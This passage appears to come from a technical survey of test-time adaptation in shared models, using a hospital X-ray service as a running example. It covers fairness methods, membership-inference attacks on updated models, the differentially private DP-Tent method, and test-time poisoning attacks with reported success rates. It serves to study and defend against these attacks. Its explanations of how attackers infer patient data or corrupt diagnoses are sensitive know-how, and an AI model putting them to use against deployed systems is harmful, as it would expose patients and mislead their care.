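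The other method, CAP-TTA, addresses bias in stories that language models write. Shen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation*, found that models trained to avoid bias often fail on unfamiliar prompts that invite it. CAP-TTA scores the risk of bias and updates a small set of added parameters only when the score passes a threshold. Shen and colleagues explain that a calculation made in advance keeps these updates fast and stable. The method changes how a model portrays groups of people, which is a different goal from making equally few errors for different groups of users.

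FairDomain's fairness module works before deployment. It feeds each patient's gender, race or ethnicity into the network, which uses the attribute to determine which parts of the image get the most weight. Adding the module to CDTrans raised the AUC by 0.010 for Hispanic patients and by 0.003 for non-Hispanic patients. The hospital would need the attribute for every patient whose image the model processes, not just for those in an audit sample.

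Other approaches use less personal information. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) uses stock sentences such as "This is a post about women and men", so it requires a list of relevant attributes but not the identity of any user. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* describes activation steering, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. This method computes the average difference between the model's internal features for standard and accented English, which requires recordings of both, and adds a correction based on that difference while the model processes speech.

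| Method | What it tries to equalise or improve | Information it needs besides the input | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeYO and DualTTA | Accuracy where a misleading cue causes errors | None about groups | During use |
| Video consistency (Honarmand and colleagues) | Gender prediction across skin tone, age and lighting | Several frames of the same face | During use |
| *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* | Shares of groups in answers to queries | A stronger model, a target distribution and estimates of group membership | During use |
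| CAP-TTA (Shen and colleagues) | Portrayal of groups in stories | A score for the risk of bias | During use |
| Activation steering (*Toward Fair Speech Technologies*) | Errors on accented speech | Sample recordings of standard and accented speech | During use, with fixed parameters |
| Fair stream learning (*Online Fairness-Aware Learning with Imbalanced Data Streams*) | Selection or error rates | The true answer after each prediction, and group membership | During use |
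| FairDomain's module (Tian and colleagues) | AUC and segmentation quality | Labelled original images, unlabelled new images and each patient's attributes | Before deployment |

A hospital sharing an X-ray model that keeps adapting could not adopt any of these methods and expect equal error rates. Methods that need no group data address only some causes of a gap, while those that target groups need attributes, labels or a trusted reference model. The hospital's most practical option is to label a random sample from each group and reject any update schedule that makes the model less accurate for any group than the frozen model.

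A method called "fair" may do nothing for groups of people. *Fair Context Learning for Evidence-Balanced Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) uses the word to mean equal treatment of possible answers. In its example, a model mistakes a photograph of a green sleeping bag on grass for a tank, because both objects often appear with green surfaces and outdoor backgrounds. The method finds the image regions that support both answers and adjusts the text prompt until those regions favour neither. The model then chooses using features that only one of the objects has. This may improve accuracy, but it equalises the influence of shared features such as grass on each answer, not the model's performance across groups of people.

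## What the updates can reveal about people, and how to limit it

Suppose the hospital's X-ray model adapts after every image, and its only adaptable parameter is an offset that it adds to every logit. An outsider with an ordinary account submits a test image to which the model gives a logit of zero, and gets back a 50% probability of pneumonia. The hospital then scans one patient, and the outsider resubmits the test image. If the patient's X-ray got a logit of +1, entropy minimisation with a learning rate of 1 has raised the offset by 0.197, and the test image now gets 55%. If the X-ray got −1, the offset has fallen by the same amount, and the test image gets 45%. The outsider has learned how the model diagnosed the patient without seeing the X-ray or the result.

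The patient's image changed the parameters, which changed a later answer, and an outsider who knew the earlier answer noticed the difference. In practice the difference would be much smaller. In a batch of 64, the same patient shifts the offset by only 0.003 and the test image's probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The other 63 patients also shift the offset. If their individual contributions have a standard deviation of 0.15 before averaging, the standard deviation of their combined effect is about six times the one patient's effect, so the outsider would have to know the rest of the batch or combine many observations.

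Anyone who holds the parameters can read the change directly, such as a vendor that collects adapted models or a second hospital that receives a copy. A thief could also get the parameters by stealing a device, because adaptation can run on small portable hardware, the subject of *Benchmarking Test-Time Unsupervised Deep Neural Network Adaptation on Edge Devices* (2022).

Recomputing batch normalisation statistics lets information pass between people more directly, because images in the same batch immediately affect one another's predictions. Some methods also carry these statistics over to later batches. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) describes one, MixNorm, that refines its estimates with a moving average over earlier test images, so traces of past patients' data can affect later patients' results through the statistics alone.

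### Leaks through the model and leaks through the log

*Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Strobel and Shokri, 2022) calls this indirect leakage. In direct leakage, an outsider gains access to the data itself, for instance by reading the hospital's log of submitted X-rays. Access controls and encryption can prevent direct leakage, but they would not have stopped the outsider in the example, who never accessed the log. Deleting each X-ray as soon as the model had answered would not have helped either.

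Protecting the updates does not protect the information in a stolen log. In *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property*, Salha-Galvan and Xu (2026) distinguish the claim that "the model is differentially private" from the claim that "the system protects the user's privacy". A hospital that audits its model for fairness will keep predictions, times, group membership and radiologists' findings, and those records need their own protection.

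A model can learn from patients' data without revealing anything private about them. For example, it may learn during adaptation that a new scanner produces darker images, a general fact that exposes nobody. Strobel and Shokri count as a privacy violation only what an observer learns about an individual beyond such general patterns. They measure violations with a game in which the model has learned from a dataset that includes a person's record or from the same dataset without it. An attacker must say which dataset was used, and would be right half the time by guessing.

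The mere fact that a person's data was used in an update can be sensitive. Anyone who learns that a particular chest X-ray was used in an update in the second week of March also learns that the patient had a scan at that hospital that week.

Average accuracy in this game can hide serious harm to a few people. An attack that identifies one member in a hundred without false alarms, and guesses about everybody else, is right only 50.25% of the time. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (Dodd, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) therefore follows the common practice of reporting the share of members an attack finds while wrongly flagging, say, one non-member in a thousand. The paper finds that the most exposed records are those the model would have handled badly without training on them. If the training data already contains many near-duplicates of a record,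 adding that record barely changes the model, so the attacker has little to detect.

### Attacks on models updated after training

The best evidence comes from ordinary retraining, in which developers update a deployed model on new labelled records. *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Machine Learning Models* (Jagielski, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who can query the model before and after an update and wants to know whether the update used a given record.

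Two versions of a model can reveal more about a person than either version alone, as a simple average shows. If a hospital reports a mean age of 60.00 for its 1,000 patients, and then a mean of 60.02 after adding one patient, the two figures together show that the new patient is about 80.

With a neural network, the attacker computes a score for the record under each version, such as the loss on its correct label, then compares the difference or ratio of the two scores with a threshold. Neither formula was always better. Jagielski and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that the older version adds nothing if the attacker keeps only a yes-or-no verdict from each version, so the gain comes from the finer scores.

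They tested the attacks on four datasets, with updates of 10 to 250 records. When developers trained only on the new records, the simpler attacks guessed membership correctly this often:

| Data | Updated version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) | 53% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 53% | 68% |
| Purchase100 (shopping histories) | 51% | 58% |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 50% | 63% |

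A stronger score, which compares the model with others that the attacker trains, widened the gap on Fashion-MNIST to 52% against 79% when the update used ten pictures. With 320 pictures, the attack was right 70% of the time, because each picture contributed less to the update.

An attacker who watches several updates can also try to tell when a record was added. On CIFAR-10, with eight updates, the best attack identified the right update or correctly ruled the record out 38% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. Jagielski and colleagues point out that the date a patient was added to a medical dataset may show when the patient fell ill.

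More recent attacks use the whole sequence of versions. Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026), in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, prove for a simple average that the sequence gives an attacker more power than the final version does, and that this power depends on the versions just before and just after the record was added. Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Timing is Everything*, consider models that both add and remove records. Their attacker trains imitation models, updates them in a similar way, and uses the resulting series of confidence scores to train a second network to recognise when a record was added or removed. The attack worked on three language models and three image classifiers, and needed no knowledge of the target's parameters or update rule. In their example, a person asks an online service about an illness for some weeks and then stops, and the series of answers could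 show roughly when the illness began and ended.

### Does a distribution shift raise the risk?

Operators adapt a model because its data have changed, so the effect of distribution shift on these attacks matters. Jagielski and colleagues measured it in two ways. In the first, a model that tells animals from vehicles meets new kinds of each. The hard version replaces aeroplanes with cars and cats with birds, while the easy one replaces cars with trucks and cats with dogs. In the second, a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the photographs come from another collection. They varied the share of the update that came from the new distribution, and their better attack was right this often:

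| Shift | 20% new | 60% new | 100% new |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds, hard | 55.9% | 63.4% | 68.7% |
| New kinds, easy | 68.5% | 58.1% | 56.2% |
| New photographs, hard | 71.8% | 69.4% | 67.3% |
| New photographs, easy | 61.4% | 61.6% | 65.2% |

The main finding, that an abrupt shift raises the risk, is based on the first row. Jagielski and colleagues argue that this happens because a model poorly matched to its new data has to fit the particular records it receives. The easy version of that shift showed the opposite trend, and covariate shift, the kind that most TTA methods address, showed no consistent trend. At every share, though, the attack did better on the hard covariate shift than on the easy one. A hospital should expect more leakage when the model has much to learn from the new images, but it cannot estimate how much more from these figures.

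The risk was also uneven. When 20% of the update came from the hard new kinds of examples, the attack was right for 78% of the new examples and 42% of the old ones. If the same holds for people, patients unlike those in the original training data would be the most exposed.

### What carries over to test-time adaptation

Nobody appears to have published a membership or reconstruction attack on a model that adapts at test time. Li and colleagues ran none, and instead argue from the extensive evidence that trained models leak information about their training data. Test-time adaptation differs from retraining in some ways that raise the risk and others that lower it.

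Tent changes few of a model's parameters, but there can still be thousands of them. ViT-Base/16, the standard vision transformer that Li and colleagues used, has 38,400 scale and shift parameters in its normalisation layers. According to the theory that Jagielski and colleagues cite, an attacker can usually tell who contributed to an average if the average has many more dimensions than contributors. An update from 64 images is an average of 64 gradients with up to 38,400 dimensions each. The comparison is weaker because the dimensions are not independent, but an attacker who has the parameters from before and after the update still has a lot of information to use.

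Tent also takes one small step per image. In the setting above, Jagielski and colleagues trained on the new records for four to ten passes, which gives a model more chance to memorise them. This difference is probably the best reason to expect a weaker signal from TTA.

The absence of labels protects privacy less than it may seem to. An attacker can still measure whether the model has become more confident, which is the aim of entropy minimisation, even though they cannot measure whether it has moved towards the correct answer. They can then compare the confidence gained on an image the model adapted to with the confidence gained on similar images it did not adapt to. In the offset example there is no difference, because the offset moves every logit by the same amount. With thousands of parameters, the update from an image usually changes that image's logit more than it changes the logits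 of other images.

Querying an adapting model can change it, a problem the attacker does not face when a model is updated by retraining. If the attacker submits the patient's X-ray to take a baseline, the model adapts to it, which makes the image a member of the data the model has learned from. To avoid this, a careful attacker would have to use altered copies or test images that have little effect on the model, like the one with a logit of zero.

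TTA's updates are small and frequent, and both features help an attacker. Small updates leaked most in the retraining experiments. Because updates are frequent, an attacker who can choose when to query may catch the model just before and just after a patient's visit, which is when Michel and colleagues find the signal. An attacker may also be able to reconstruct the new records. Jagielski and colleagues describe earlier work by Salem and colleagues in which an attacker recovered features and labels of the new records only by querying the model before and after the update. That attack was designed for small updates that use only new data, like Tent's.

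A hospital could test whether its model's updates reveal which X-rays the model has processed. It could prepare 200 artificial X-rays, feed a random half into the stream at recorded times, and check whether the model's confidence on each image just before and just after those times shows which half was fed in. It should run these checks on frozen copies of the parameters so that they don't change the model. Failing to tell the halves apart would not prove the model safe, because a better attack might succeed.

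### Limits without a formal guarantee

The simplest protection is to reset the model after every input, which leaves no trace of that input for the next user to observe. Keeping a separate copy for each patient or ward reduces the number of people who can see a trace.

The hospital could also report only the diagnosis and withhold the probability. Fu and colleagues found that label-only answers made their attack less successful, as did dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, but these defences often made the model less useful. Hiding probabilities doesn't guarantee protection, as the offset example shows. The outsider's test image sits exactly on the decision boundary, so even a tiny update to the model determines whether the answer is "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Withholding the probability doesn't stop someone who holds the parameters, because they can compute it themselves.

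### Clipping and noise

Differential privacy puts a limit on every attack, including ones that nobody has invented. Let D and D′ be two streams of test images that differ in one image, and let A be the adaptation algorithm. A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S] + \delta$$

A small ε means that swapping one patient's X-ray for any other image barely changes what an observer is likely to see. The δ allows a small probability of failure, which Li and colleagues set at one in a million.

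Their private version of Tent, DP-Tent, handles each batch as follows.

1. It computes the gradient of the entropy for each image separately.
2. It clips each gradient. If the gradient is longer than a chosen limit C, the software shrinks it to length C and keeps its direction.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, and adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation Cσ to every coordinate of the sum.
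4. It divides by the number of images and updates the parameters with the result.

In symbols, with g for the gradient of image i and B for the number of images in the batch,

$$\bar g_i = \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\ \lVert g_i\rVert/C)}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{B}\Big(\sum_i \bar g_i + \mathcal{N}(0,\,C^2\sigma^2 I)\Big)$$

The proof is short. Replacing one image replaces one clipped gradient in the sum. The old and new gradients each have length C at most, and in the worst case they point in opposite directions, so the sum moves by no more than 2C. This maximum is the sensitivity. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the noise gives

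$$\mu = \frac{2C}{C\sigma} = \frac{2}{\sigma}$$

The clipping limit cancels, so the strength of the guarantee depends only on σ. A guarantee of μ means that telling the two streams apart is at least as hard as deciding, from a single draw, whether a bell curve with a standard deviation of one is centred on 0 or on μ.

Ordinary private training uses each record many times, and each use adds to the privacy loss. DP-Tent uses each image in only one update. Later updates start from parameters that already contain the noise, and further computation on a private result can't make it less private. The privacy loss for an image, μ, therefore stays at 2/σ however long the model runs, provided the image is never reused. If the software replays its stream five times, μ grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.24.

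The guarantee covers the parameters and whatever other people can learn from them, but not the patient's own result, which the model computes from the unprotected X-ray.

Epsilon is hard to interpret on its own, but μ can be converted into limits on what any attack can achieve. The third column below gives the highest accuracy an attacker could reach when choosing between two equally likely images. The fourth gives the largest share of true cases the attacker could identify at a false-positive rate of one in a thousand. Both limits hold even if the attacker knows every other image in the stream and sees every version of the parameters. The last column gives DP-Tent's accuracy on ImageNet-C.

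| ε | Noise σ | Best possible attack accuracy | Most cases found at one false alarm in 1,000 | DP-Tent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.594 | 55% | 0.2% | 58.5% |
| 5 | 1.966 | 69% | 2% | 60.8% |
| 10 | 1.084 | 82% | 11% | 62.1% |
| 15 | 0.777 | 90% | 30% | 62.6% |
| 20 | 0.619 | 95% | 56% | 62.9% |

An ε of 1 gives strong protection for a single image, while an ε of 20 rules out very little. Real attackers know less than the theory assumes and may learn much less than ε allows, but how much less is unclear. When Jagielski and colleagues attacked privately retrained models, they demonstrated a privacy loss of about a quarter to a half of the theoretical ε. This gap between demonstrated and theoretical loss was smaller than earlier work had found for models without updates.

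At ε = 1, the noise in one update is about 26 times as long as the longest possible average gradient if C is 1, a batch has 64 images and all 38,400 parameters adapt. Adaptation still works because the noise points in a new direction each time and partly cancels out, while the useful part of the gradient accumulates. Over the 782 batches that make up one ImageNet-C corruption, a gradient of length 1 that always pointed in the same direction would add up to a length of 782, and the noise to about 735.

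### Why batch normalisation and the filters had to go

The proof assumes that replacing an image changes only that image's gradient. Batch normalisation breaks this assumption because it normalises each image using the mean and variance of the whole batch. Replacing one image could then change all 64 clipped gradients and raise the sensitivity from 2C to as much as 128C. Li and colleagues therefore used two networks with layer normalisation, ViT-Base/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. This restriction matters because recomputed batch statistics supplied most of Tent's gain on the CIFAR benchmarks. A hospital whose model relies on those statistics cannot make it private by adding noise to the gradients.

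The sample filters in EATA, SAR and DeYO cause a similar problem, because when a filter rejects an image, the software divides the sum by a smaller number and so gives every other image more weight. EATA also keeps a running average of earlier predictions, which retains information about earlier people without protecting it. SAR's emergency reset relies on a running average of entropy. Li and colleagues removed all of these.

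The researchers kept the components that depend on only one test image at a time or on none at all. These included EATA's penalty for drifting from the source model, DeYO's weighting by shuffled patches, and COME's loss. One calculation in SAR would have used each image's gradient twice, so they replaced it with one based on the previous noisy update.

The software can also keep a filter if it always divides by the full batch size, so that a rejected image counts as zero. Li and colleagues tested this and saw no significant improvement, although the filter helped EATA slightly at ε = 20, where it scored 64.7% with the filter and 63.0% without. At ε = 1, EATA scored lower with the filter, at 56.9% against 58.5%.

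### What privacy costs in accuracy

The main experiment adapted ViT-Base/16 continually to the heaviest level of all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. The source model was right 55.0% of the time.

| Method | Original | Clipping only | ε = 20 | ε = 10 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 60.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% | 62.1% | 58.5% |
| EATA | 65.9% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 62.1% | 58.5% |
| SAR | 60.8% | 61.7% | 59.6% | 59.4% | 57.4% |
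| DeYO | 61.0% | 62.7% | 58.6% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| DeYO with COME | 66.4% | 67.5% | 64.7% | 63.6% | 58.0% |

DP-Tent clips its gradients and adds noise for privacy. An operator who does not care about privacy can clip without adding noise and reach 64.9% accuracy. Against that baseline, the noise lowers accuracy by 2.8 points at ε = 10, the weaker privacy setting, and by 6.4 points at ε = 1. Clipped Tent gains 9.9 points over the source model, and DP-Tent keeps 72% of this gain at ε = 10 and 35% at ε = 1. Comparing DP-Tent with ordinary Tent understates the accuracy lost to privacy, because ordinary Tent does not clip its gradients. DP-Tent is 1.3 points more accurate than ordinary Tent at ε = 10 and 2.3 points less accurate at ε = 1.

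The other four methods lost accuracy even compared with their original versions, by 1.2 to 2.9 points at ε = 20. At ε = 1, all five were within 1.2 points of one another. Without its filters, EATA is nearly the same as Tent, and heavy noise hides most of the remaining differences, so a hospital that wants strong privacy has little reason to choose a complicated method.

Clipping each image's gradient is useful on its own. With C = 1, every gradient in the Tent experiment exceeded the limit, so the software shrank them all to the same length and no image could dominate an update. Clipping the batch's average gradient did not work, because one extreme image can still set the direction of the average, and accuracy stayed between 57.5% and 59.8%. Discarding every image with a gradient longer than 1 removed all the images, so the model had no data to learn from.

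Results elsewhere were mixed. On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, ordinary Tent lowered accuracy from 59.2% to 54.2%, while DP-Tent raised it to 61.2% at ε = 1 and clipping alone raised it to 68.6%. On ConvNeXt-Tiny in the continual setting, DP-Tent at ε = 10 reached 50.9%, compared with 45.6% for clipping alone. On elastic distortion, clipping alone scored 9.2% and DP-Tent scored 40.5%, so either the noise or better-chosen settings prevented a near-collapse there.

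Noise can also reduce accuracy. When Li and colleagues reset ViT-Base/16 between corruptions, DP-Tent at ε = 1 averaged 56.6%, slightly better than the source model, but on fog it scored 41.7%, compared with the source model's 65.8%. On ordinary photographs with no shift, the private methods lost between 0.4 and 3.3 points at ε of 1 or 5. Noise reduces accuracy most when batches are small, because it is spread over fewer images. At ε = 1, DP-Tent scored 59.4% with 128 images per batch and 55.7% with one.

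The extra computing time is minor. Adding privacy protection slowed DeYO with COME the most, from 230 to 294 milliseconds per batch, an increase of 28%. DP-Tent took 189 milliseconds per batch, compared with 174 without the protection.

### One person, many images

The guarantee protects one image, and patients are rarely one image. Someone in intensive care may have a chest X-ray every day. If a person's k images fall in k different batches, the privacy loss grows with the square root of k:

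$$\mu_{\text{person}} = \sqrt{k}\;\frac{2}{\sigma}$$

At σ = 8.594, the setting that gives ε = 1, one image has a μ of 0.23. A patient with a hundred images in a hundred batches has a μ of 2.3, or an ε of about 13. The hospital could truthfully advertise ε = 1 while giving this patient a weaker guarantee than a single image gets at ε = 10.

A person loses more privacy when their images are in the same batch than when they are spread over separate batches. Replacing all k of a person's images in one batch can change the sum by 2Ck, so μ grows in proportion to k. Ten images in one batch weaken the privacy guarantee as much as a hundred spread over separate batches.

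| One person's images | μ | ε | Best possible attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 1 | 55% |
| 10, in separate batches | 0.74 | 3.5 | 64% |
| 100, in separate batches | 2.3 | 13 | 88% |
| 10, in the same batch | 2.3 | 13 | 88% |

When a scanner takes several views of a patient in a row, they tend to end up in the same batch. The hospital can correct for this by adding up each patient's gradients within a batch and clipping the sum to C, so that the patient counts as one image. It can also cap the number of updates each patient can influence. Images over the cap would still receive a diagnosis, but the software would count their gradients as zero and still divide by the full batch size. Both measures require the adaptation system to know which images belong to the same person, so it has to handle patient identifiers that it would not otherwise need.

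The alternative is to add more noise. To give the patient with a hundred images an ε of 1, σ would have to rise tenfold to about 86. That could erase DP-Tent's remaining gain over the source model, which is only 3.5 points.

### Tuning on patients' images

An operator also has to choose a learning rate and a clipping limit, and a poor choice can make the model much less accurate. At ε = 10 and a clipping limit of 1, DP-Tent scored 60.0% with a learning rate of 0.01 and 8.3% with 0.05. Li and colleagues chose the settings that scored best on ImageNet-C itself, and the ε they report covers only one run with those settings. If a hospital tries several settings on the same patients' images and keeps the best, each trial uses the images again, and an ε calculated for one run doesn't cover that reuse.

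They estimate in their appendix that publishing slightly noisy accuracy scores adds only about 0.001 to ε. The trials themselves add far more. Fourteen runs at ε = 1 multiply μ by the square root of 14, which brings ε to about 4.2, though Li and colleagues cite private selection methods that keep the total privacy loss at two to three times that of a single run. A hospital that tunes informally and reports only the final run overstates its privacy protection.

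Tuning on other people's data avoids the problem if the settings transfer. Li and colleagues tuned on ImageNet-R and tested on ImageNet-C. DP-Tent lost no accuracy at ε = 20 and 2.2 points at ε = 1, but at ε = 5 it fell from 60.8% to 41.0%, far below the source model. The hospital would need images from patients who have agreed to this use, and enough labels to detect such a failure.

### Requests for erasure

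A patient may ask the hospital to delete an X-ray after the model has updated on it. The clipping and noise used for differential privacy limit what anyone can infer from the image's effect on the parameters, but they don't remove that effect. Whether a small, noisy influence counts as personal data is a legal question. The hospital can remove the influence completely by restoring a version of the model from before the X-ray arrived and repeating every later update without it. To do that, it must have kept everyone else's images, which increases the risk of direct leakage. Repeating the updates also uses those images a second time, so the privacy accounting must include both uses.

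Deleting a patient's data can itself identify the patient. Fu and colleagues tracked a small language model's confidence on a single text through 80 updates. The developers removed the text at the 36th update and restored it at the 70th. The model's confidence settled soon after the text was added but kept fluctuating long after it was removed, and Fu and colleagues' attack uses this difference to tell additions from deletions. If the hospital rebuilds its model each time somebody asks for deletion, an outsider who compares the model's answers before and after may be able to work out whose X-ray was removed.

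Resetting to the source model on a fixed schedule avoids both difficulties. Each patient's influence on the live model ends at the next reset, and because the schedule is fixed, the timing of a reset does not reveal whether anyone has asked for deletion. A reset does not remove a patient's influence from copies of the adapted parameters that the hospital has already shared, or from answers that an outsider has saved.

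## How malicious inputs can harm other users

If a hospital diagnoses X-rays with a shared model that keeps updating on its inputs, an attacker can submit malicious inputs that change other patients' diagnoses. This attack, called test-time poisoning, does not require altering those patients' X-rays or breaking into the hospital's computers. In a fixed model, a malicious input cannot affect other patients' diagnoses.

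### Harm within a batch and harm that lasts

An attacker can harm other users most quickly through recomputed batch normalisation statistics. Suppose a batch of four X-rays produces activations of 1, 2, 3 and 2 at one point in the network. The third patient's value is above the mean of 2. If an attacker replaces the fourth image with one that produces 12, the mean rises to 4.5, and the third patient's value is now below it. After the layer subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, its output for that patient is −0.34 instead of +1.41. This change affects every later layer, so the patient may get a different diagnosis from the same X-ray.

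Larger batches reduce each image's influence. In a batch of 200 where the benign images have an average activation of 2, a single malicious image would need an activation above 202 to push the batch mean past 3, while ten malicious images would each need one above 22. But a real network normalises many activations in many layers, so an attacker can combine small shifts.

If the model computes fresh statistics for every batch, this harm ends with the batch. It lasts longer when hostile images change something the model keeps, such as its parameters or a running average of the statistics. In the two-class model whose only adaptable parameter is an offset added to every logit, entropy minimisation pushes hardest on a logit of about 1.54, where the push is 0.224. An attacker who supplies six of the 64 images in each batch, and keeps their logits near that value, raises the offset by 0.021 per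 batch at a learning rate of 1. If the other patients' pushes cancel out, 50 batches raise it by about 1.05. The model then diagnoses pneumonia in a healthy patient whose logit would have been −1, even if the attacker has stopped supplying images.

Resetting after every batch prevents only the lasting harm, and handling images singly prevents only the harm within a batch. Full isolation requires both.

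### Attackers who can see the whole batch

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In a white-box threat model, the attacker can read the target model's current parameters. In a grey-box one, the attacker typically knows the original model, perhaps because its developers published it, but not how later updates have changed it.

In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) studied the attacker with the most knowledge, a malicious insider who can read the model's current parameters and everyone else's images in the batch before choosing what to submit. The insider has no access to the training data and, in most of the experiments, does not know which adaptation method the model uses. In the paper's Distribution Invading Attack, the insider submits a few images designed to make the model misclassify someone else's.

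They tested the attack on six methods, including Tent and one that only recomputes statistics, with batches of 200 images at a medium level of corruption. In each trial they picked one victim image and one wrong label at random. The attack counted as successful only if the model gave the victim image that label. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates among the six methods.

| Benchmark | 5% of batch hostile | 10% hostile | 20% hostile |
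|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 23–26% | 46–55% | 83–93% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 26–47% | 72–94% | 99.9–100% |
| ImageNet-C | 93–99% | 100% | not tested |

The most quoted result, a success rate of over 92% with 5% hostile images, holds only for ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-10-C, attacks with the same share of hostile images succeeded about a quarter of the time. The difference could be due to ImageNet-C's larger images, which give an attacker more pixels to change, or to the deeper network the team used for it.

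In these trials, the hostile images did not have to look natural. When Wu and colleagues allowed only changes that people can barely see, they needed 32 hostile images per batch instead of 16 to succeed almost every time on ImageNet-C. They also disguised hostile images as ordinary photographs taken in snow and added 20 of them to batches of snowy photographs. This attack succeeded in 64% to 68% of trials on the three methods reported. People would find it hard to screen out these images by eye, because they resemble the snowy photographs the model is supposed to adapt to.

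An attacker may want to harm everyone in the batch. With 20 malicious images in the batch, Tent's error rate on the other ImageNet-C images rose from 45.5% to 75.0%. An attacker may instead want to harm one person without anyone noticing. On CIFAR-10-C, one version of the attack with 40 malicious images succeeded in more than 75% of trials and lowered accuracy on the remaining images by only about two percentage points.

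The version of Wu and colleagues' attack that harms everyone uses the correct labels for other people's images. Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, objected that even an insider would not know these labels. With 20% of each batch malicious, the attack raised Tent's error rate on CIFAR-10-C from 19.7% to 33.6% when it used the correct labels, but only to 20.7% when it used the model's own predictions instead.

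Rifat and colleagues then built an attack that needs no correct answers. It disturbs the internal features that the model uses to tell classes apart, and it raised Tent's error rate to 38.0%, more than the attack with labels had. The effect grew steadily with the attacker's share of the batch:

| Hostile share of batch | Tent's error rate on other CIFAR-10-C images |
|---|---|
| None | 19.7% |
| 5% | 24.8% |
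| 10% | 30.0% |
| 20% | 38.0% |
| 40% | 48.2% |

The objection about labels does not apply to the targeted attack in the first table. To make the model give one victim a particular wrong answer, the insider needs the victim's image and the wrong answer, but not the correct answers for the rest of the batch.

### Attackers who see only their own inputs

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that assuming an attacker can see other users' images and the model's current parameters exaggerates the danger. A cloud service does not normally show users one another's images, and its parameters change on servers that an attacker cannot read. Sending many trial queries may also set off an alarm. They therefore consider an attacker who has only the original model and the answers to the attacker's own inputs, and who uses those answers to update a private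 copy so that it roughly matches the live model. This attacker must also act while other people are using the service, and cannot submit everything before adaptation begins.

Su and colleagues tested seven adaptation methods on the most severe corruption level in CIFAR-10-C. Five earlier attacks, adjusted to follow these rules, raised the average error rate from 18.3% to between 18.7% and 21.7%. The team concludes that adapting models are more robust than researchers had believed. It then designed two stronger attacks under the same rules, which raised the average error rate to 35.6% and 36.3%, so the finding of robustness applies to the earlier attacks.

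The average also hides large differences between methods. These are the error rates on other users' images for five of the seven:

| Method | No attack | Most harmful earlier attack | More harmful of the two new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7% | 33.8% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 23.4% | 45.2% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 19.9% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.3% | 18.1% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% | 19.1% |

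CoTTA and ROID both keep an averaged version of the model that changes slowly, which probably explains why the attacks barely affected them. With no adaptation, the model's error rate was 43.8%. Under attack, Tent did worse than that, but CoTTA and ROID still did far better.

On ImageNet-C, the stronger of the new attacks raised Tent's error rate from 63.5% to 78.0%, still slightly below the frozen model's 82.1%. On CIFAR-100-C, one of the earlier attacks made Tent more accurate. Tent's error rate was 60.3% without an attack, worse than the frozen model's 46.2%, and fell to 33.9% with the hostile images. These images may have interrupted a drift that was already making the model worse.

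Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, consider an attacker who wants the model to fail only on inputs that carry a chosen mark, or trigger. In the hospital, the trigger might be an unusually shaped metal marker that one clinic places in its X-rays, and the attacker would want the model to answer "no pneumonia" whenever the marker appears.

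The attacker knows the original model but not the adaptation method, the updated parameters or anyone else's images. The attack works when the attacker's images are in the same batch as images marked with a trigger. Nguyen and Nguyen tested it on five adaptation methods, including Tent, with two visible triggers. The attack raised the share of marked images that the model gave the attacker's chosen label from less than 4% to 79–96% on CIFAR-10-C, 67–93% on CIFAR-100-C and 88–97% on ImageNet-C.

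For these results, the attacker supplied half of every batch, a ratio that Nguyen and Nguyen say they took from Su and colleagues. When the attacker's share varied evenly between 10% and 50%, attack success averaged about 60%. When the share was mostly near 10%, success fell to about 38%. Success also depended on the type of network. On CIFAR-10-C, it ranged from 37% to 76% when a ResNet-50 replaced the ResNet-32.

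The attack hardly changed how often the model gave each answer, so a hospital that tracks the share of patients who receive each diagnosis could miss it. The same check would reveal a collapse. However, the attack made the model noticeably less consistent when it classified slightly altered copies of the same image, so a monitor that compared its answers across such copies might detect the attack.

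### An attacker who never sees the model

Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, assume an attacker who does not know the model's parameters or architecture and does not see its outputs. The attacker does know which adaptation method the service uses and has data similar to the model's training data. For most adaptation methods, the attacker uses a stand-in model to create malicious images, then submits them to the service.

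The study's best-known result is a fall in accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83% after only ten hostile images. It comes from a ResNet-50 classifying uncorrupted CIFAR-100 photographs, a task for which the model needed no adaptation. The adaptation method was Dynamic Unsupervised Adaptation (DUA), which takes one image at a time and updates a running average of the batch normalisation statistics. (The paper's introduction attributes the drop to a different method, test-time training, but the starting accuracy matches the model that Cong and colleagues used with DUA.)

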